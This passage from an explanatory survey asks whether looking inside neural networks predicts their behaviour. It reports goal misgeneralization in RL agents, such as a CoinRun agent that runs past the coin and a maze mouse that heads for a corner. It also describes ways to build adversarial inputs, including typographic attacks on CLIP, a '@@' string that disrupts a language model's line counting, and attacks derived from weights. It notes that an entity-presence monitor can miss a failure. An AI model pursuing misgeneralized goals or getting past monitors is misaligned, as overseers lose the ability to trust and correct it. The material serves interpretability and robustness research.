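Liang and colleagues traced much of the collapse to the marker. They paired each 30-token input with a 20-token input that started the same way. Since a token can attend only to earlier ones, the shared relations had the same activations in both. Only the marker, which comes last, could attend to the ten extra relations. On steps 12 to 19, the long inputs produced the correct entity 5.5% of the time. When they copied in the marker's activations from the short input just before each step, this rose to 83.6%, almost the same as the short input's 84.0%. The marker's attention to the relevant relation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.43.

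The signal for "ready" weakened as well. The gap between "ready" and "used" stayed near 28 units up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd. The network hardly ever recovered from a mistake. In a separate set of 64 inputs of 30 tokens, every run went wrong. In 22 of them the correct entity reappeared later, but it never lasted to the end.

These first mistakes came after about seven passes on average, when the network was still on steps it had been trained on thousands of times. Extra tokens in the input disrupted steps that worked perfectly in shorter inputs, so the newness of later steps was not the only problem.

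Nothing on 12-token inputs clearly pointed to the collapse. Accuracy was perfect and the "ready" signal was strong, and the signal stayed strong for several relations past the training limit. The researchers explained the collapse afterwards, by running longer inputs and comparing them with shorter ones. Predicting it would have required calculating how the marker's activations change as tokens are added, and the program-like description leaves out those quantities.

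The other design failed in a similar way through a different mechanism. It sets the number of passes independently of problem length and carries each intermediate entity from one relation to the next. With the number of passes that worked best, it solved 96.9% of problems with 11 relations, 40.6% with 19 and 3.1% with 29. The researchers found that an entity can remain readable in the activations after the model can no longer use it, so a monitor that checked only whether the right entity was present would miss the failure. They could still identify an early entity 96.9% of the time five passes after it first appeared. But when they copied its activations to a later position, the probability of the correct next entity was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy. Adding a "fresh" direction raised the probability from 0.038 to 0.698.

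### Right answers without the expected steps

A network can also succeed on longer problems without following the procedure researchers expect. Another of Liang and colleagues' tasks is to start with a number and, for each number in the input, multiply the current result by it, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, the first design correctly solved inputs longer than those in training, but the intermediate results were hard to find in its activations until the last few steps.

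The arithmetic may explain this. If the next multiplier is 10, then s = 3 gives 31, and s = 8 gives 81, which is also 31 modulo 50. Later steps depend only on the 31, so the network can get the right answer without distinguishing the two values of s. This shortcut isn't available with a prime modulus, because multiplying by anything other than a multiple of the prime keeps different remainders different. The first design handled longer inputs for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. With 11, the intermediate numbers were much easier to find.

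Weak traces of the intermediate numbers don't prove that the network skipped them, because it may store them in a form that the researchers' method can't read. But if the network does use the shortcut, an account based on the intended procedure would predict its answers on ordinary sequences while misdescribing how it reaches them. Those predictions would fail on inputs that leave nothing to discard, which for a modulus of 50 are sequences whose multipliers share no factor with 50, such as 3, 7 and 9. A researcher who suspected the shortcut could predict more errors on these sequences than on ordinary ones of the same length, and then test that prediction.

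## Would looking inside have revealed goals that generalize wrongly?

An agent, a network that chooses one action after another, can fail differently from an adder that gets a sum wrong by losing a carry. On unfamiliar inputs, it may still act skillfully but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this and distinguished it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. The paper uses "goal" to mean a reward that the agent's behavior appears to maximize, without implying that the agent has desires.

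Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

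"Reach the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The coin had some influence even on the original agent, which missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

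### Two outputs that disagree

The CoinRun network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward from the current image. Training uses the value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During play, only the policy chooses actions.

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. Someone who saw only these estimates would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall.

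The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept running right and went through.

The reward was for the coin, the value estimate favored the wall, and the policy moved right. On training levels these amount to the same thing. Once the wall was open, even an accurate account of the value estimate would have wrongly predicted the agent's actions. To forecast behavior, researchers have to study the path from the image to the policy, even though the value estimate, a single number, is easier to read.

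### What an earlier inspection found

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues looked inside a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had reported this failure. The agent failed only about one level in 200. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. They also estimated how much each feature contributed to the agent's value estimate. Coins usually raised it and hazards usually lowered it. Once, the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

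To check the labels, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one. The edited network therefore still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

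This agent had the same flaw as the later one and ran past the coin to the end on levels where the coin had been moved. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. A reader might well have expected the agent to go after coins, because coins had been found to raise its value estimate. This internal evidence came before the odd behavior was known, but did not lead anyone to predict that behavior.

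Hilton and colleagues had not tried to make such a forecast, but they described the problem that would have made it difficult. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide credit between them in many ways. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The first two rows of the table use their numbers, and the third adds a case where the coin has no effect.

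| Effect of coin, effect of wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0, +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks give the same estimate on every training level. Looking inside can help because a good method of assigning credit would distinguish the rows even on a training image. But that method would describe only the value estimate, and the policy may divide the credit differently.

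If the researchers had removed the coin feature, as they did with buzzsaws, and the agent had still run to the end of training levels, it would have been hard to tell whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. The coin is out of view for most of a level, so even an agent that goes for coins has to run right until it sees one. A more informative test would be to create a false coin signal off the agent's usual route and see whether the agent turned toward it.

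### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made this kind of edit in another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and has to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues chose this network because they already knew about that behavior, so the internal evidence came after the behavior had been observed.

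About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting them, the researchers found eleven channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the cheese's location, though other information in them also has some effect.

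Next, they raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a location they chose. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to steer toward places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one. On 13 × 13 mazes, a measure of how readily the mouse took the path to the chosen square rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

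A channel that tracks the cheese does not by itself reveal the agent's goal, because it may encode only the cheese's location, which an agent could use for some purposes and not others. The edits are better evidence because they show that this information changes the mouse's route, and that it has less influence in some parts of the maze. In principle, someone could have made the same edits with the cheese in its usual region and predicted that the mouse would sometimes go to cheese elsewhere. But Mini and colleagues already knew how the mouse behaved in those cases, so their results do not measure how accurate such a prediction would have been.

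When they did predict the mouse's choices, they used the layout of the maze rather than the network's activations. Their formula combined the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the length of the path from that square to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

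Interventions can also mislead because they may work in only one direction. The researchers took the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

### A planner that prefers the first route it completes

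In Sokoban, a player has to push boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network trained on 10 × 10 levels, which updates its activations several times before each move. According to their account, it plans like this:

1. Certain channels store the plan. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.
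2. The plan grows square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

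Previous work had shown that the network fails on some large levels, such as zigzag corridors on grids bigger than 15 × 15. The account explained these failures only after they were known. On a 40 × 40 level, the plan's activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of the route never met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, which supports the explanation, although a larger factor could trap the plan in a loop. The network's last layer accepts only 10 × 10 levels, so a small classifier replaced it in these tests. The classifier picks the same action as the network 77.9% of the time.

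Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a preference that nobody had observed. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so training favors short routes. But they found nothing in the plan channels that penalizes length. Short routes usually win because they have fewer squares to fill in, so they connect sooner. The researchers therefore suspected that the network chooses whichever route it completes first, even if it is longer.

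To test this, the researchers planted two partial routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one two, it chose the short one. This second result fits a preference for either the shorter route or the one closer to completion, so most of the evidence comes from the first. If the network chose whichever route was completed first, the first test should have produced a tie, because both routes had the same number of squares missing. The researchers attribute the long route's win to its higher activation when it reached the target.

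This is the best case for looking inside, because the internal evidence came before the behavior. But the prediction was fairly narrow. It concerned a choice between planted routes, and in ordinary levels the network usually does take the shorter route. Even for ordinary behavior, the account does not predict when the network will switch from one box to another, or explain why a small change to an obstacle that should not matter sometimes changes the plan.

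### Forecasts from training history

People can sometimes predict how a goal will generalize without looking inside the network. Before publishing the maze results, the project's leader, who posts online as TurnTrout, described how the network had been trained and invited readers to forecast its behavior. One reader expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was nearby, perhaps within five squares. Another also expected that beyond some distance the mouse would go for the corner. Both were broadly right that the mouse would mix the two goals and that distance would matter. They reasoned from the training setup and the type of network, although the first had talked with the team about its results and may have picked up hints.

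It is harder to guess which of two visual cues an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than color.

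Brown and Young studied which goals an agent keeps when it trains on one task and then another. Their agents moved through small mazes toward an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some had one goal throughout, while others switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

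The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gives each object a score s, and assumes the agent picks object A over object B with probability 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held out from fitting. After training on a second task, an agent still favored features of its first goal, even ones the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, which limited how much it came to favor the new feature.

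Their model of this process gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises its features' values until the goal reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version, the total is 1, all values start at 0, and an object's two features share any increase equally:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
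| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first task, a red ring already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so it needs only 0.5 more. Red and ring each gain 0.25. The agent in the second row would therefore prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest goal was a ring. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

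The full model, which has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, also predicted choices for types of training that the researchers left out when fitting it. For example, a version fitted only to agents trained on one task predicted the choices of agents trained on two. These predictions for new agents still required data on how similar agents chose between objects in the same kind of maze. A version that ignored the order of the tasks did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

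Brown and Young ultimately want to understand language models, which developers also train in several stages, some meant to shape a model's values. They point out that training these models further on a new objective has produced unexpected and often worrying behavior. But they tested their method only on maze agents, and a language model's goals may not divide into features as neatly as colored shapes do.

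### Separating goals that coincide

Two goals can be hard to tell apart even if they do not coincide perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

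*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a training level as unable to separate two goals if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one. Suppose total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels do separate the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once an agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this agent. If 90% of later levels separate the goals, and the agent can lose more than 0.5 on each of them, its average loss on later levels can exceed 0.45.

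The theorem proves only that training can end with the wrong goal. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer.

Inspecting the finished network raises a difficulty similar to the puzzle about two inputs that are always equal. A network trained with the coin always beside the wall may represent both the coin and the wall, so finding a coin feature does not establish that the coin determines where the agent goes. A complete account of how the policy combines the two could settle the question from the weights. Nobody had such an account for the CoinRun or maze agents, and even the detailed description of the Sokoban network is incomplete.

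If no training level separates the cues, researchers have to do it themselves. They can edit the network's internals, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese signal, or change the input, for example by moving the coin. An internal edit needs no new level, but it may produce activations that no real level would. A new level avoids that problem, but it separates only the goals that call for different actions on it. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not going for the coin, but researchers needed the open wall to show that it was running right rather than to the wall.

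Both approaches also depend on someone thinking of the rival goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method that works without anyone having to identify the wrong goal. A second program searches for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, and the agent then trains on them. In theory, an ideal version of this method rules out large losses from a wrong goal on any mix of the levels it can search. In their experiments, current versions were more reliable than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the unusual levels it finds, and it must be able to generate levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior.

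## Do adversarial inputs break networks whose mechanisms are known?

Adversarial inputs are the hardest test of a mechanistic account. An account that is right on average will mostly be right on randomly sampled inputs, but an adversary can search for inputs on which the account's small errors all push the output in the same direction.

An adversarial change to an input can move a linear unit's output far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose the unit multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard for a person to notice. If the changes go up or down at random, most of their effects cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. If each pixel goes up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the effects add up,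 and the output moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10.

A researcher might leave these weights out of an account of the unit because no single pixel changes the output by more than 0.001. The account's predictions would then be off by about 0.1 under random noise and by 10 under the chosen change. The same effect helps explain why the earlier search for a circuit's worst prompts found gaps far larger than the average.

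Knowing a network's mechanism also makes adversarial inputs easier to find. Anyone who knows the signs of the weights can write down the most damaging change without searching for it, and researchers have used partial accounts of real networks in a similar way.

### Written labels and an image classifier

CLIP is an OpenAI image classifier trained on pictures paired with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports what its neurons respond to. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another neuron, which the researchers associate with finance, responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

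If one neuron responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks, adding dollar signs to an image might make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When researchers put several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Ordinary words can also cause errors. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" is written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that a handwritten note was enough to make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

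Studying the neurons was only part of how the researchers found these failures. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed attacks with written text after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. This knowledge of how the network works is coarse, and someone could have gained it by showing CLIP pictures of words. The finance neuron supports a more specific prediction, because "$$$" doesn't name the wrong answer.

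A list of neurons would also miss some failures. OpenAI notes that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspect that CLIP stores this information across many neurons, where their inspection would not reveal it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identified circuits behind the written-label failures years after those failures became known.

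### Text that disturbs a character count

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. This is hard because the model receives text as tokens, without direct information about how many characters each one contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

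According to their account, the model works as follows:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. A typical head attends to that break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its estimate is roughly the number of tokens times four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens.
2. The heads' outputs add up to a point on a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. The position along the curve represents the count.
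3. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
4. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it expects next.

The researchers tested this account causally. When they replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

The count starts from the last line break, so anything that draws the heads' attention away from the break should disturb the count. To find such a distraction, Gurnee and colleagues examined the same heads on a wider range of text. Some of the heads also attended to "@@", a marker in git diffs (records of changes to code). In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from this marker.

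The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the marker as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. When the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, its answers depended on the length of the text after the "@@", as expected if the marker restarts the count.

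To test whether any unusual string would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly strings found in code or used as separators, disrupted that prediction substantially. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more, which is better evidence for the account than the "@@" example alone.

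*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case where causal analysis led to a specific prediction of failure. But the account of line breaking in prose supplied only part of that prediction. The researchers knew from it what kind of distraction to look for, but they found "@@" by running the heads on other kinds of text.

### A list too long to count

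A stronger prediction comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. In one task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". By their account, one part of the network marks every open bracket, an attention head averages those marks over all tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts "]]".

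This method ought to fail in two situations. The table uses made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

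Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]", and a long enough nested list made it predict "]". The second failure occurred in both the isolated circuit and the full model, and it varied with the strength of the activation that carries the average.

Ordinary transformers of similar ability, without the restriction on weights, also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method. They may also fail for a more general reason, since attention tends to spread out as inputs get longer.

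Here the researchers used their account of the circuit to predict which type of input would make it fail and what wrong answer it would give, before running it on other text. But they chose this circuit partly because it looked simple. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the account leaves out another 59 components. The account can therefore predict these two failures without ruling out others.

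Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, constructed adversarial images from a network's weights alone. Their classifiers of handwritten digits use a layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input, x, instead of applying relu. The score for a digit is then exactly

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each v is a pattern of length 1 at right angles to the others, and each λ is its weight. Adding t times the pattern v₁ to the input changes the score by λ₁(2t v₁·x + t²) and leaves the other terms alone, so the formula gives the effect of the attack in advance.

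The patterns also revealed weak points in networks trained without added noise. They emphasized a few stray pixels, a sign that the network had overfitted to its training images. The exact formula depends on the unusual layer, and the method does not work on ordinary ReLU networks.

### Failures outside the account

The IOI circuit also led researchers to a failure that their understanding of the circuit did not fully explain. In the original passages, one name is repeated and the other is the correct answer. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name too, the share of passages on which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was only 0.4% when the added sentence used the already repeated name instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the failure.

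The direction of the effect matched the account, but the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second mention of both names. This could not happen in the sentences Wang and colleagues had analyzed. They say their analysis does not cover this behavior, and that someone could have found the examples without knowing the circuit.

In other work, researchers find failures by searching for them and use the mechanism only to help explain them. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) first identified the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms. The researchers then found inputs that made the model fail by using its gradients, which show how each change to an input affects the error. They used the circuit only after that, to locate the components responsible.

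A related problem is that an explanation built from the features active on one sentence may be of little use for a paraphrase. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the set of most active features can change substantially when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. The paper adds that some change is reasonable on adversarial inputs, because the model itself may be behaving differently.

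Researchers did not fully understand the mechanism of any of these networks, so these cases don't show whether a full understanding would prevent surprises. The best-understood networks are of little help. For example, researchers have run every possible input of the network that adds modulo 113, so an adversary has nothing left to discover. Image classifiers and language models have far too many possible inputs to run them all, but researchers only partly understand their mechanisms.

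Any explanation of a network's mechanism that is short enough to use leaves out small terms, and an attacker can choose an input on which those terms add up to a large effect. Only a proof that bounds their sum in the worst case would rule out such an attack.

### More features than dimensions

One explanation of adversarial inputs is that networks store too many things in too little space. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and when there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

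a_j + the sum over all other i of a_i (v_i·v_j).

The second part is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose each of 500 other features overlaps with feature j by 0.04 or −0.04. On an ordinary input, ten of them might be active with strength 1, and their interference would typically be about 0.04 × √10 = 0.13. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. But if an adversary activates all 500 with strength 0.05, choosing each sign so that the interference adds up, the total is 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1, and the network responds as though feature j were present.

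This could explain why accounts of a network's mechanisms are incomplete, as well as why the network is vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A researcher describing feature j will naturally ignore overlaps of 0.04, because they look like noise on ordinary inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, argues more broadly that translating a network's distributed representations into a readable causal model loses an unknown amount of information.

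Interference also makes it harder to say what a complete account should include. Bushnaq and colleagues test their descriptions by letting an adversary choose which pieces of the weights to remove. They point out that the adversary can exploit random interference in parts of the network that an input doesn't use, so a very strict test would reject some descriptions they would consider correct. They have no fully satisfying rule for how strict the test should be.

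Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether vulnerability to adversarial inputs is linked to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, and varied how often the features were active, which changes how many the network stores. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Training on adversarial inputs made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

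Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is weaker. Nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in such a network, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. The error was lower for versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack on the standard network raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a simpler attack raised it only to 128.

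### Forecasting the direction of an attack

If interference causes these failures, the overlaps between features should reveal what a successful attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the most effective attack for a simple linear network. The network compresses its input with a matrix W and then scores each class by comparing the result with that class's direction, w. To move an input from class s to class t, the best small change is proportional to

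Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

A standard search found attacks whose cosine similarity with this prediction ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same.

They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changes the classifier's answer from truck to car should also raise or lower the scores of unrelated classes, depending on how those classes' directions in the narrow layer overlap with this change. For illustration, suppose the directions are (1, 0) for truck, (0, 1) for car, (0.6, 0.8) for ship and (0.8, −0.6) for horse. The change from truck to car is (−1, 1), so the ship score should rise by 0.2 and the horse score should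 fall by 1.4. In one of their real examples, the attack did raise the ship score and lower the horse score.

Researchers can predict these side effects from the weights of the last layer, without running any images. In a classifier with ten classes and a two-dimensional layer, the predicted and measured side effects had a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded in that network, so something other than this overlap must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial weakness but is not necessary for it.

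The very narrow layer is artificial, and it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 58.7%. However, increasing weight decay had a similar effect in networks without such a layer. The number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can remove idle parts of a network, which eliminates one source of unexpected behavior, but in this experiment it seems to have strengthened another.

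### Fragile patterns in the data

A rival explanation is that adversarial inputs exploit patterns that help with the task. Photographs of cats might share a faint texture that people never notice. A network that relies on this texture will do well on ordinary photographs, but adding a little of it to a picture of a dog can make the network classify the dog as a cat. On this view, the network makes the error with the same mechanism that gave it the right answers in training.

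The best-known evidence is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images slightly so that a network would misclassify them, gave each image the wrong label that matched the alteration, and trained a network on the result. That network still classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried some real information about the classes.

Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can explain this too, because an attack activates combinations of circuits that are useful for the task. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a pattern's fragility depends on how the network represents it. The pattern could be robust if it is stored at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them. In their simple task, attacks succeed even though every part of the input is real evidence for one class. Superposition can therefore cause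 the weakness without any fragile patterns in the data, though this does not show that it is the main cause in ordinary image classifiers.

The two explanations may also describe parts of the same process. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Elimadi that networks trained to resist attacks represent fewer features and mostly drop fragile ones. Dropping them leaves fewer features to overlap. The ResNet18 result therefore can't show whether the network became more robust because it lost fragile features or because the remaining ones interfered less.

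If an attack exploits a fragile pattern, researchers could predict the failure from a mechanistic account that includes the texture detector, provided they recognize a feature people can't see. If it exploits interference, they could identify every feature correctly and still not predict the failure, because it is caused by overlaps between features, which the account treats as noise.

Gorton and Lewis hope that work on robustness will also make networks easier to interpret, since reducing superposition would help with both. The 2026 paper tested a version of this idea by training standard and robust copies of GPT-2 small that were equally good at the IOI task. It found that simpler representations do not always come with smaller circuits.

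## Can internal patterns predict new behavior without a full mechanism?

Nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a large network, but partial evidence from inside a network may be enough for some predictions. Three studies tested this. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict which of two rules a network would follow on new inputs. Huang and colleagues used the activations behind a language model's correct answers to detect its wrong ones. Banerjee and colleagues compared circuits to rank image classifiers. The first two studies reach different conclusions about whether such evidence must identify what causes the network's output.

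### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal and, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Equal count | Nesting | Where such strings appear |
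|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training |
| `((()` | false | false | training |
| `())(` | true | false | new inputs only |

The last string breaks the nesting rule because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could get them all right with either rule. The 1,000 new strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but broke the nesting rule, so a network that counts should accept them all and a network that checks nesting should reject them all.

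The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 networks with different random starting points and data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90%, including three that rejected everything. In some cases, changing only the starting point or the order of the data changed the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

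Eighteen networks followed an unintended rule on new strings, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the false ones and would have been only about 75% accurate.

All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to follow the same rule at some stage of training. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that other parts of the network override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect on the outputs for familiar strings determined the outputs for new ones. Weight decay seems to remove the leftover rule, since every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting.

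### Attention as a sign of the rule

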